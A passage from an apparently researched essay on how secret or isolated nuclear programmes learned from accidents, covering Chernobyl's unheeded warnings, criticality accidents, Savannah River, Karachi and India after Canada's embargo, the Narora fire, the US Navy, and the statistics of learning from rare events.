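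The facts were usually still available, and GAO acknowledged that Brunswick's own event report was public. But the public no longer saw the judgement that other plants should worry about the event.

Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check the regulator. In 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing some INPO reports on safety there. The NRC answered that its own reporting rules would have revealed any significant problem. It then told its inspectors to read all of INPO's evaluations of their plants, but not to copy them or take them away.

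INPO could not easily solve this by removing the names and publishing the rest, as ASRS does. The United States had only about a hundred reactors, and their event reports were public, so anyone could have matched an anonymous analysis to its plant. Some lessons did reach the public indirectly. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory used INPO's equipment failure data from 1998 to 2007 to study how reliably emergency generators start, and Lochbaum could discuss their results even though he could not cite INPO's own reports.

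A secret reactor operator could have studied Brunswick's event report and the NRC's published notices as easily as any American utility. But without INPO's help, which the utility had, the operator would have had to find the Brunswick report among all the others filed that year and realise that it described a danger to other plants.

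## Secret accidents in the Soviet and American nuclear programmes

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel burst in the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power plant. The staff at Chernobyl ran reactors of the same type, but ten years later they still did not know what had caused the accident. In late 1983 engineers found that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power of these reactors. The designers wrote to the plants about it, but nobody changed the operating instructions. The weakness behind the Leningrad accident and the shutdown problem both contributed to the explosion of Chernobyl's fourth reactor on 26 April 1986.

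### How the reactor could run away

The reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which cooling water flows through more than 1,600 separate tubes that hold the fuel. Graphite around the tubes slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs some neutrons. If more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and makes still more steam. This effect was absent with fresh fuel but became strong as the fuel aged.

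The control rods had a second weakness. Most of them had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators pulled one of these rods all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out before the absorber arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up at first. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

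Both dangers grew when few rods remained in the core. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods still holding the reaction back. They had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. Their instructions described the margin as a way to keep the power even across a large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might not work if the margin was too low. This description comes from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their first account of the disaster and reprinted a Soviet commission's findings.

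### Leningrad, 1975

The Leningrad crew was taking one of the reactor's two turbines out of service when an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying the load. The reactor then shut down automatically, according to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), which is based mainly on the memoirs of people involved. A reactor that has just lost power builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and operators have to pull out control rods to compensate if they want to restart it. Before the channel burst, the crew was running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods.

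The first Leningrad reactor was a test bed for the whole series. One of its shift heads recalled that the staff and builders made 2,500 technical decisions that changed the original plans, and the chief designer acknowledged that many of these went into later reactors. But the designers passed them on as altered equipment, and other plants did not necessarily learn the reasons for the changes.

The ministry that ran the Soviet weapons programme also ran the Leningrad plant, and after the accident it set up a commission. Its members understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and in May 1976 they asked for further work on a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. An operator elsewhere who believed this would have checked the fuel channels and learned nothing about the danger of running with few control rods in the core. The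 Soviet commission that reviewed Chernobyl found the explanation unconvincing and wrote that the people in charge of operating the other RBMKs never learned the real causes.

Some news may have reached Chernobyl informally. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer, was on a placement at Leningrad at the time, and he kept working at Chernobyl until the early 1980s. Yusov and colleagues note that he was effectively an outside observer and did not see the accident. Even if he told his colleagues what he had heard, he could hardly have given them the commission's analysis.

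A channel also broke in Chernobyl's first reactor on 9 September 1982, when the crew raised the reactor to 20% power during a trial run after an overhaul. The KGB's Kiev office informed Moscow the next day in a secret message, *On the Emergency at Chernobyl NPP* (1982). The IAEA's advisers thought the 1975 and 1982 accidents had already revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK but had led to very limited changes at most.

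### A warning that arrived and was ignored

Engineers discovered the effect of the control rods during start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, in November and December 1983. Engineers also measured it at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which was starting up at about the same time. Chernobyl therefore had its own measurement, but its operators needed someone to explain what it meant.

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, warned that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction if the reactor had just dropped to half power. It expected a closer analysis to find other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the design institute told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and require the others to be at least half a metre inside the core. The limit never entered the operating instructions.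 According to the IAEA, many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The letter was also a poor warning, because a plant that followed it exactly would still have been in danger. The Soviet commission later calculated that a reactor could have met the letter's proposed limit with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

| Period | What the designers knew | What the plants' operators learned |
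|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | The Leningrad accident came from the reactor's design, and the shutdown system needed to be faster | A fuel channel had a manufacturing defect |
| 1980 | A lower margin made the reactor less stable, and low power could concentrate the reaction in one part of the core | The margin helped to keep the power even, and no rule set a minimum power |
| 1983–84 | An emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction | The design institute intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods; the plants' instructions stayed the same |

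The commission concluded that the designers knew of the flaws but had not calculated their consequences and did not understand that the flaws could lead to a disaster. If so, the designers could have shared everything they had measured without conveying how urgent the problem was.

### What the Chernobyl crew could have done with the lessons

On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the crew was testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts, but the power dropped unexpectedly to about 30. The crew raised it to only 200 and went ahead with the test. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, was building up in the reactor, so the crew had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep the power up. The instruments for calculating the reactivity margin, the equivalent number of rods left in the core, were about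 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. When the operator pressed the shutdown button, the rods went in and the power surged. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what began the surge, but thought the insertion of the rods was probably decisive.

The Leningrad crew had also lost power suddenly and then run the reactor with too small a margin. An honest account of that night would have given Chernobyl's operators a real example of what could follow, and a reason to treat 15 as a safety limit. They already knew the number, but on the previous day they had run for more than six hours with a margin of 15 or less, although their instructions told them to shut down. They might have ignored a warning too. I think it would more likely have had some effect, because breaking a rule about spreading power evenly is much less serious than disabling the emergency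 shutdown.

Psychologists found that Chernobyl's staff were typical of Soviet plants. The Soviet commission also described how another RBMK could have reached the same state without anyone breaking a rule. After an automatic power reduction from full power with a normal margin, the margin could have fallen below 15 within about an hour, and any attempt to shut down could then have had a similar result. Every RBMK crew therefore needed the information.

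Sources differ on how much to blame withheld information for the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's advisers listed nine broader problems behind it, including poor exchange of safety information among operators and between operators and designers. Others were the operators' poor understanding of their plant, a design that fell short of Soviet safety standards, inadequate safety analysis and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. In his foreword to the same document, the agency's director general gave communication more weight, calling its failure, together with unclear responsibility, critical. Chernobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* goes further and gives a critical part to the reactor's creators for not telling the staff about shortcomings they knew of, but the plant has an obvious interest in defending its employees.

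The Soviet commission ranked the reactor's design first among the causes of the Chernobyl accident. It also reported that the system rewarded staff for output over safety, and that until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the weapons ministry. A sharing network could not have corrected any of that. Secrecy explains the failure to learn from the Leningrad accident fairly well, because the plants received a misleading account of its cause. It explains much less about Ignalina, where the plants received a warning but the designers failed to follow it up.

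The American reports on Three Mile Island were public, but the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on their lessons, including the need to evaluate operating experience systematically. Some other isolated programmes made better use of foreign publications.

### The same mistakes in separate weapons programmes

Operators in the Soviet and American nuclear weapons programmes could not talk to each other at all. A criticality accident is an unplanned nuclear chain reaction, usually outside a power reactor, that can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation within seconds. Three American and three Russian specialists pooled their countries' records in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), which covers 60 accidents. Of these, 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, with 13 in the Soviet Union or Russia,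 seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan.

The two countries handled different amounts of material in different ways, so the tally does not show that the Soviet programme was twice as dangerous. The causes are more informative. A liquid containing uranium can be safe in a narrow bottle but start a chain reaction in a wide tank, because fewer neutrons escape through the sides. In January 1958 workers at Mayak, a secret site in the Urals, lifted a vessel of uranium solution by hand and tilted it to empty it. The solution changed shape, a chain reaction started and three of them died. Five months later, at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, uranium solution drained unnoticed into a 55-gallon drum and exposed eight workers, all of whom survived. Staff at neither site could have read about the other's accident.

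Criticality accidents, which are uncontrolled nuclear chain reactions, also recurred where staff could have learned from earlier ones. Mayak had seven between 1953 and 1968. In 1964 a worker at a private fuel plant in Rhode Island died after pouring uranium solution from a narrow bottle into a wide tank, although American plants had already had several criticality accidents with solutions. Two Japanese workers died after a similar error in 1999, although accounts of the earlier accidents had been in print for decades.

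Los Alamos published the first edition of *A Review of Criticality Accidents* in 1967, according to a later revision (Stratton and Smith, 1989). From then on, Soviet engineers could in principle read about American accidents, while Americans could not read about Soviet ones. But accidents in processing plants became rare in both countries. Sixteen of the 22 happened before 1967, and of the six that followed, three were Soviet or Russian and one was American. If access to the other country's accident reports had been the main cause, the Americans should have improved less than the Soviets. Each programme probably learned mostly from its own accidents and redesigned its vessels.

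Experience and published accounts did not always protect individuals either. Two Los Alamos physicists died after assembling nuclear material by hand in 1945 and 1946. In June 1997, a Russian scientist with 20 years' experience of such experiments died within three days of an accident with enriched uranium and copper at a weapons laboratory, according to *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998).

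The review is a technical catalogue, so any claim about secrecy has to come from comparing its cases. The comparison suggests that secrecy made the two programmes discover the same danger separately, and that some people died as a result. It does not show how many accidents sharing information would have prevented.

### Savannah River's thirty incidents

At Savannah River, in South Carolina, the chemical company Du Pont ran reactors that made material for American nuclear weapons. The plant's existence was public, but details of its accidents stayed inside the weapons programme. In 1985 a supervisor there wrote a memo to his superiors listing 30 incidents since 1957. Fuel rods melted in one, and a chain reaction nearly went out of control in another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*.

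When two congressional committees released the memo in September 1988, the Department of Energy, which owned the plant, said it had not known about the accidents until that August. Within days it acknowledged that Du Pont had reported them to the department and its predecessor over 28 years (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The reports seem to have stopped with local and regional managers. It is unclear whether the operators of the department's other reactors ever saw them.

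So Du Pont had not hidden these incidents from the Department of Energy, which owned the plant. The failure looks more like the one after Davis-Besse, when the NRC had the information but did not pass it on. Plant staff were slow to report some problems, though. In August 1988, operators having trouble restarting the P reactor did not tell their managers or the department until the reactor shut itself down, and they reported a small rise in power only the next day. The department ordered the reactor shut, according to GAO's *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988). Officials also worried that Du Pont was not telling them everything about structural problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates* described a 19 April internal memo about cracks in a pipe that the company had only just reported.

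When the department examined the plant's management, it found operator training and safety procedures far below the standards of commercial plants, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). By then, INPO teams were visiting the commercial plants. The plant was also under pressure to keep producing, because its reactors made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Half of the tritium decays about every 12 years, so the warheads need regular refills.

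Only one of these accounts directly blames secrecy, and it comes from a defender of the plant. Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a rebuttal of the press coverage, denies that anyone concealed the memo and notes that its contents went to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. But it concedes that the facilities had not kept up with the outside world in all respects, partly because they were unique and partly because of security restrictions. These two reasons are hard to separate, since even without the restrictions Savannah River would have found few reactors similar enough for comparison.

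### WANO and the visiting engineers

Chernobyl gave utilities in other countries reason to worry about plants they had never seen. Their executives met in Paris in 1987 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with Soviet and Western operators as members. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Chernobyl Accident* that the disaster led to major changes in cooperation between East and West, although the RBMK was too unusual for the accident to have had much technical relevance elsewhere.

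WANO adopted INPO's system of event reports and visiting teams. The visits, known as peer reviews, began in the early 1990s. They were voluntary at first, but hosting them later became a normal duty of membership. WANO does not make the results public.

The history of the RBMK shows why written reports would not have been enough without visits between plants. A visiting engineer who had read the design institute's letter of February 1984 could have checked Chernobyl's operating instructions and seen that the letter's new limit was missing. At Leningrad, a visitor could have asked how many control rods were in the core before the channel burst, and then doubted that a manufacturing defect fully explained the burst. Visits also let the hosts ask how other plants handle the same problem.

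This is possible only if the visitors know where the plant is and who runs it. WANO is for commercial operators, so weapons reactors like those at Savannah River stayed outside. To take part, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreign engineers into sites such as Mayak, which it left off its maps and did not admit existed.

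## Isolated nuclear programmes that found other ways to learn

Chernobyl's operators were told too little by their reactor's designers, but Pakistan and India lost contact with theirs altogether. Canada had supplied power reactors to both countries. It ended nuclear cooperation with India after India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from an earlier Canadian-supplied reactor. On 23 December 1976 it also cut off Pakistan's supplies of fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*. Yet Pakistan's reactor at Karachi was still generating electricity in 2012, and India built a fleet of reactors from the Canadian design.

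These two countries offer some of the best evidence that an operator can learn when its natural partners refuse to talk to it. Further evidence comes from the US Navy, which reviews its reactor incidents in private, and from the British and French weapons programmes, which drew on advice from American experts.

### Karachi without its supplier

The Karachi plant was a small CANDU, a Canadian type of reactor that runs on natural uranium and uses heavy water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. Canadian General Electric built the plant and handed it over complete. Pakistan had no input into the design and imported nearly all the equipment, according to Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*. But Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which supplied most of Canada's power reactors, had agreed to support the plant throughout its life, including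 by providing health and safety information and operating experience from the two older Canadian reactors on which Karachi was modelled.

The plant ran short of fuel and essential spares. Its energy availability factor, roughly the electricity it was able to produce as a share of a year's output at full power, fell from 40.5% in 1976 to 2.7% in 1979. Pakistan's atomic energy commission completed its own fuel factory in 1977 and began loading Pakistani fuel in 1980. Canadian bundles probably stayed in use for some years after that, because Shabbir's *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities* dates the plant's operation entirely on Pakistani fuel from August 1990.

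To replace the lost expertise, the plant set up departments that a Canadian utility would not have needed. *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, a review written in about 1995 by Hussain, a member of the plant's organisation, lists a group that designed and made mechanical parts, a computer group, an inspection laboratory and two training centres. Programmers spent 15 person-years rewriting the software that controlled the reactor's power.

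Staff could deal with an unfamiliar fault if they could see it. In 1989 one of the six steam generators developed a small leak, which grew to four kilograms an hour by the end of 1990. The plant ran at half power on four steam generators, which no CANDU plant had tried. Meanwhile, staff built a mock-up and practised on it, then plugged the single leaking tube. They had considered asking for Canadian help but found they did not need it.

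Karachi's staff had more trouble with parts that had not yet failed. A rubber gasket in a heavy-water valve became brittle with age and gave way, causing a large spill. Newer valves had two gaskets, but Karachi's had one, and the plant began inspecting and replacing them more often only after the spill. Six other valves, used to shut the reactor down quickly, had special seals fitted by the supplier, and Karachi had neither spare seals nor drawings of them. By the time of Hussain's review, staff had opened only one of these valves for inspection, and only once.

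The plant had 280 outages in its first 23 years. Hussain blames most of them on the loss of the supplier's support, although his breakdown also includes faults on Karachi's unstable electricity grid and staff mistakes.

### What India learned from a burst tube in Ontario

On 1 August 1983 a fuel channel in the second reactor at Pickering, in Ontario, suddenly leaked heavy water. Ungrin (2026) writes in *The 1983 G-16 problem at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station* that the reactor had run for more than 12 years with remarkable reliability. The pressure tube, which holds the fuel inside the channel, had become brittle and split along about a metre of its length. It was made of Zircaloy-2, an alloy also used in India's Canadian-type reactors.

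Indian engineers could not ask the Canadians directly what had happened. Business India (1996) reported that they had only "some general discussion in international conferences" to go on. On that basis, they switched to a zirconium alloy containing niobium for the second reactor at Kakrapar and for the reactors then planned at Kaiga and Rajasthan, and monitored the older plants closely.

But Kakrapar's second reactor started up only in January 1995, more than 11 years after the Pickering tube burst. According to CCNR (1996), a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power, every earlier Indian reactor of this type used the old alloy. Three of those reactors started up between 1989 and 1992, well after the burst. Perhaps their construction was too far along to change the tubes. By May 1995 engineers had found hydrogen blisters in several tubes at Rajasthan's second reactor, and its operator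 expected to spend at least three years replacing them all.

India had some advantages over Pakistan. Its engineers had finished Rajasthan's second reactor after the Canadians left, and they adapted the design for later plants. From January 1976 a national safety review committee met almost monthly to discuss how the existing plants were running, according to a history by India's nuclear regulator, the AERB. India also kept a British supplier, GEC, which tested turbine blades for Rajasthan in 1976 and continued to advise on the turbines at later plants.

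India could also take spare parts from one reactor for another similar one, while Karachi had no sister plant to borrow from. When turbine blades broke at Madras in 1987, engineers took a replacement rotor from Kakrapar, which was still under construction.

### How badly did the cut-off hurt?

Mian took figures from the IAEA for the energy availability of CANDU-type reactors from the start of operation to the end of 1997. They suggest that isolation was costly, especially for the oldest reactors:

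| Reactor | First chain reaction | Relationship with Canada | Lifetime energy availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering 1, Canada | 1971 | Canadian | 63.2% |
| Karachi, Pakistan | 1971 | Cut off in 1976 | 28.6% |
| Rajasthan 1, India | 1972 | Cut off in 1974 | 23.1% |
| Rajasthan 2, India | 1980 | Cut off during construction | 46.2% |
| Wolsong 1, South Korea | 1982 | Supplied by Canada, never cut off | 84.6% |
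| Madras 1, India | 1983 | Built by India | 55.2% |
| Kakrapar 2, India | 1995 | Built by India | 70.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Karachi. Its best year since start-up was 1974, before the cut-off, when it reached only 52.8%. Hussain says that for its first 15 years the plant usually had to run below full power because the city's grid was too small to take more. He says the plant was available 55.9% of the time. Mian blames poor management as well as the embargo, and says the commission did not run the plant particularly well even after solving the fuel problem.

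In the Indian figures, the later plants did better, but they were newer as well as home-built, and Kakrapar 2 had run for less than three years. They still fell short of Wolsong. None of these numbers measures safety directly, since a plant's output can be poor when its operators are cautious enough to shut it down.

### Canada returns, for safety only

The IAEA never shut out India or Pakistan. Its inspectors kept checking that nobody was diverting fuel from Pakistan's Karachi plant to weapons, and a team visited in 1985 to review the plant's operating safety. India had been on the IAEA's board since the agency was founded.

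Canadian utilities set up the CANDU Owners Group in 1984 to exchange operating information. According to annual reports that Martin collected, the group talked with the Canadian government in 1988 about admitting India and Pakistan, and both countries joined its information exchange in mid-1989. The Karachi plant joined the newly founded WANO the same year. Hussain attributes the change to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which had persuaded the industry that it needed to promote safety everywhere.

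Under a May 1990 policy, Canadian engineers could help the Karachi plant only through the IAEA, and only with measures the agency had recommended. When the plant asked for help replacing ageing parts of its refuelling machine, Canada did not accept that this was a safety matter, although the machine holds back the reactor's pressurised coolant while it is attached. Full commercial cooperation took much longer, and Canada concluded a nuclear agreement with India only in 2010, according to its regulator, the CNSC.

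Even so, the help answered questions that Karachi's staff had struggled with alone. In 1989 they found that two of the reactor's fuel channels had sagged, one by 49 millimetres. Pakistan's regulator held the reactor to about 60% of capacity until 1993, when Canadian engineers helped to remove the worse channel. The engineers traced the fault to a leaking joint in that channel and found the others they inspected in good condition. Staff at Canadian plants had met similar problems and knew how to deal with them.

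WANO sent 20 experts for a two-week review in November 1994. The plant also connected its computers to the networks of WANO, INPO and the owners' group, so its engineers could look up whether a fault had occurred at other plants. By the time of Hussain's review, the plant had stopped using its booster because of concerns about cooling it. Canadian plants had also stopped using theirs.

Opening up the plant also brought a warning. In November 1992 the president of Canada's nuclear regulator, working from limited information that included an IAEA report, advised his government that "continued operation is imprudent". Pakistan kept the plant running. Hussain's review cites the IAEA's earlier findings that the plant met its operational standards but leaves this episode out.

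CCNR argues that the Karachi reactor and the two at Rajasthan would probably have had to close without Canadian help. They had already run for over a decade without it, so the claim is too strong for the early years. It is more plausible for the 1990s, when old pressure tubes had to be inspected or replaced. Hussain, though proud of the plant's self-reliance, accepts that a country running a nuclear plant needs its supplier's help because it cannot match the supplier's research and experience on its own.

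### The warning about Narora's turbine

At about 3:30 a.m. on 31 March 1993, two blades broke off a turbine at the Narora plant in northern India. They smashed other blades, and the unbalanced machine tore itself apart. Oil and hydrogen escaped and caught fire.

The fire burned through four sets of power cables, and the plant lost electricity for 17 hours, according to *Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010). Smoke drove the operators out of the control room for almost 13 hours. The emergency control panel had no power either. The reactor had shut down, but its fuel was still producing heat. Some operators climbed to the top of the building with battery-powered lamps and opened valves to pour in boron, which absorbs neutrons, so that the chain reaction could not restart. Others started diesel fire pumps to supply cooling water.

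Water kept circulating through the reactor without pumps, as the designers had intended. A committee of the Parliament of India (1993) reported that nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped. Ramana and Kumar nevertheless consider the fire the closest India's nuclear establishment has come to a catastrophe. The Nuclear Power Corporation (NPC), the state company that ran the plant, denied that the reactor had been on the brink of a meltdown.

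GEC, which designed the turbine, had already found small cracks in similar blades elsewhere and had sent a warning. Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999) printed letters from NPC and A. Gopalakrishnan, who became head of the AERB in 1993, disagreeing about what happened to that warning. Both agreed that GEC had advised its customers to inspect the blades after 20,000 operating hours. NPC planned to do so, but the blades failed after about 16,000 hours, and NPC blamed swings in the grid's frequency.

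Gopalakrishnan replied that GEC's figure assumed low vibration, and that NPC should have realised blades on the unstable northern grid would fatigue sooner. He added that Bharat Heavy Electricals, the Indian company that built the turbine, did realise this and recommended a new blade design. He said in Outlook India's *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'* that this advice arrived a couple of years before the fire. Ramana and Kumar date GEC's original message to 1989, but they rely on Gopalakrishnan for this part of the story. NPC's letter did not address the manufacturer's recommendation. But even by NPC's own account, it had received a warning about cracks and assumed the inspection interval was safe without checking that it suited NPC's conditions.

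NPC also had a warning from the reactor next door. Small rods tie the long blades of these turbines together and keep them from vibrating at a dangerous frequency. In December 1992, three months before the fire, engineers found 30 rods missing or broken in the turbine of Narora's second unit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India*. They replaced that unit's rotor, but the article mentions no check of the first unit before the fire. Investigators later found several rods missing in the first unit, and tests in Britain showed that blades without rods could resonate at the turbine's normal speed.

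People could also learn about the danger from unprotected cables without a foreign supplier's letter. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, American regulators demanded better protection, and engineers in other countries followed. India had a similar fire of its own in 1985, when an overheated cable at Rajasthan disabled four pumps. Narora still started up in 1989 with the cables for its four backup power supplies in the same duct and no fire-resistant material between them.

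The Narora fire is therefore weak evidence of the harm done by isolation, since India had already received the lessons from its supplier, the public record and its own plants. NPC applied these lessons after the fire. Engineers found fine cracks in blades at Madras and replaced the rotor, and they modified the turbines at Madras, Narora and Kakrapar. The first unit at Narora was out of service for 22 months.

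### The US Navy's closed fleet

The US Navy has run nuclear submarines since 1955. Its central office, Naval Reactors, oversees their reactors from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the office and led it until 1982. The Navy does not publish its incident reports or share them through an industry network such as WANO.

Inside the Naval Reactors programme, however, crews report equipment faults and departures from procedure to headquarters, including many that did no harm. Engineers there decide whether the ship has found the real cause, and they can order a change on every ship with the same equipment. Examiners also board each ship regularly to watch its crew run drills. The arrangement resembles INPO's, except that Naval Reactors can give orders, and the people who send and read the reports all work for the same programme.

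The Navy can draw on the experience of a fleet that, by its own count, has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. American civil plants had accumulated only a small fraction of that by the time of Three Mile Island, and Karachi has never been able to add more than one reactor-year a year. The Navy lost nuclear submarines in 1963 and 1968, but attributes neither loss to a reactor accident.

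Even this programme did not rely entirely on itself. Westinghouse and General Electric, which built civil reactors, also ran its laboratories. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia reported in 2003 that Naval Reactors had trained thousands of its people on the lessons of the Challenger accident. People also moved from the nuclear navy to the civil industry. Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the submarine Nautilus, became INPO's first president.

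The Navy is not a secret operator, though, because the existence of its reactors is public knowledge, and its contractors, Congress and foreign ports can all ask about them.

### Advice between allies

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries. Britain carried on alone and tested its own bomb in 1952. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that let them exchange secret information about weapon design and let Britain buy an American submarine reactor. They published the agreement but kept the information exchanged under it secret. Each side could then consult specialists in the other country who had faced the same problems.

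France had no such agreement, and American law still restricted what officials could tell it. *The Covert French Connection* (1989), an article in *Foreign Policy* by the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman, describes how officials got round this. From the early 1970s, French weapons experts explained their plans and American experts indicated whether the French were on the right track, a practice those involved called "negative guidance". Ullman relied largely on interviews with officials, so the details are harder to check than those of the British agreement.

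Negative guidance let the French ask questions while the Americans disclosed very little, and it could save the French from pursuing a bad design for years. But it depended on the French having an idea to put forward. An expert who could only react to their proposals might have been unable to mention a danger they had not thought of, whereas a network such as INPO's sends out warnings without being asked.

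France also had to trust the Americans with its plans. It could do so partly because it had openly tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, so the Americans already knew whom they were helping. The two governments kept the help secret.

### What made the substitutes work

Of all these programmes, the US Navy's depended least on outsiders, mainly because of its size. After finding a fault on one submarine, it could check all the others. India could do the same on a smaller scale, as it did after the Narora fire, but its plants had not run long enough to show how old pressure tubes would fail, which the Canadians found out first. Karachi had a single reactor and often learned about an ageing part when it broke.

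Karachi's engineers also had years to learn to make fuel, and Pakistan could let the plant stand almost idle in the meantime because it provided only a small part of the country's electricity. The equipment changed slowly enough that a technician who understood the control software in 1980 could still use that knowledge in 1989. The operator of an AI model that its developer replaces every few months would have less time to use what it learned.

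Every programme that got outside help had a partner that knew what it was running. GEC could warn India about its turbine blades because it had designed them, and the IAEA could send experts to Karachi because Pakistan had told it about the plant. The Narora fire shows that a partner's warning does little good unless someone inside the organisation checks whether it applies and has the authority to act on it.

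A country may be able to use a known reactor to learn lessons for one it would rather not discuss. While Pakistan was seeking Canadian help for Karachi, it was also building a reactor at Khushab to make plutonium. That reactor reportedly used natural uranium and heavy water as well, and Mian thought Pakistan might have copied or diverted technology imported for Karachi, though he offers no evidence that it did. If it did, Khushab's engineers could have benefited from the owners' group without belonging to it. But like the crew of a secret flight reporting to ASRS, they could have raised only problems that a known reactor might also have had.

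## How little one operator can learn from its own rare events

Karachi's engineers had one reactor and few failures to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, studied how organisations learn from events they seldom experience. Some examine a single event in great depth. Others count near misses, or work out what might have happened but did not. The researchers warned that these methods do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what an event meant.

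### Making more of thin experience

An airline can learn more from one unusual event by treating it as a detailed story instead of a single data point, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022). Staff break the event into smaller ones, study how these connect, and compare how people with different expertise interpret them. In 1974, a pilot, a controller and a chart designer would probably each have found a different fault in the approach to Dulles.

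A detailed account of one accident does not show which conditions mattered. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, pointed out that the conditions before a single accident may be precursors or just coincidences, and that a dispute over who should pay can obscure the real causes. After an aircraft accident, ASRS analysts routinely search their database for near accidents in similar conditions, because a condition that recurs is less likely to be a coincidence. An operator with only its own records has few similar events to search for.

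Near misses can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this finding did not reach the right people at the FAA, and nobody corrected the problem until after several accidents.

It is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one accident. Sandman writes in *Warning, or False Alarm?* that safety professionals treat the ratio as known and fairly constant, but that in other situations people have little idea what it is. An operator that counts six near misses a year should expect an accident about every 50 years if the ratio is 300 to one, but about every five years if it is 30 to one.

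Incident counts can also mislead when the exposure is unknown. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of two sectors of airspace. Climbing or descending aircraft account for 70% of incidents in the first sector and 50% in the second, but aircraft spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending in the first and only 10% in the second. An hour of climbing or descending therefore produces nine times as many incidents as an hour of level flight in the second sector, and the same number in the first. Given these incident percentages, workshop audiences usually pick the first sector as having the bigger problem with these manoeuvres.

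The NRC's precursor calculations are a systematic way of imagining events that did not happen, but their risk model covers only the sequences of events its builders thought of. Without such a model, people mostly have to guess at the probabilities. An engineer at Karachi could easily have imagined a rubber gasket failing, but would have needed a record of other gaskets to estimate how soon.

*Experiencing the Improbable*, a later paper on organisational learning, separates two views of a rare event. It can be something unusual to make sense of, or a probability to estimate from how often the event occurs. A single operator can do a fair amount to make sense of its own rare events, but it is badly placed to estimate their probability because it has so few of them.

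### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a certain kind of failure happens to each operator once in 50 years on average, at a steady rate and independently of earlier failures. The rate *r* is then 0.02 per operator-year. The exposure *T* is the number of operator-years that someone has watched. If we divide *T* into many short slices, the chance of no failure in each slice is slightly less than one, and multiplying all these chances together gives e^(−*rT*) for the whole period. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

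1 − e^(−*rT*)

An operator that watches for three years has *rT* = 0.06 and a 5.8% chance of seeing the failure. If twenty operators each pool three years of observations, *rT* is 1.2 and the chance that at least one of them sees it is 70%.

An operator that has seen no events can still put an upper bound on their rate, *r*. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*T*, or one event a year after three years without any.

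| | One operator | Twenty operators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure over three years | 3 operator-years | 60 operator-years |
| Chance of seeing the failure at least once | 5.8% | 70% |
| Upper bound on the rate if nobody sees it | 1 a year | 0.05 a year |

After three clean years, the lone operator cannot rule out a rate of one failure a year, fifty times the true rate of 0.02. It would need 150 clean years to bring its upper bound down to that rate. With a clean record, the pool's bound would be much closer to the true rate, but the pool has only a 30% chance of having one, and otherwise it will have at least one failure to study.

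These figures assume that operators notice every failure and report it to the pool, and that all twenty have the same failure rate. If their rates differ, the pool's bound applies to the average, and the rate at one badly run plant could be well above it.

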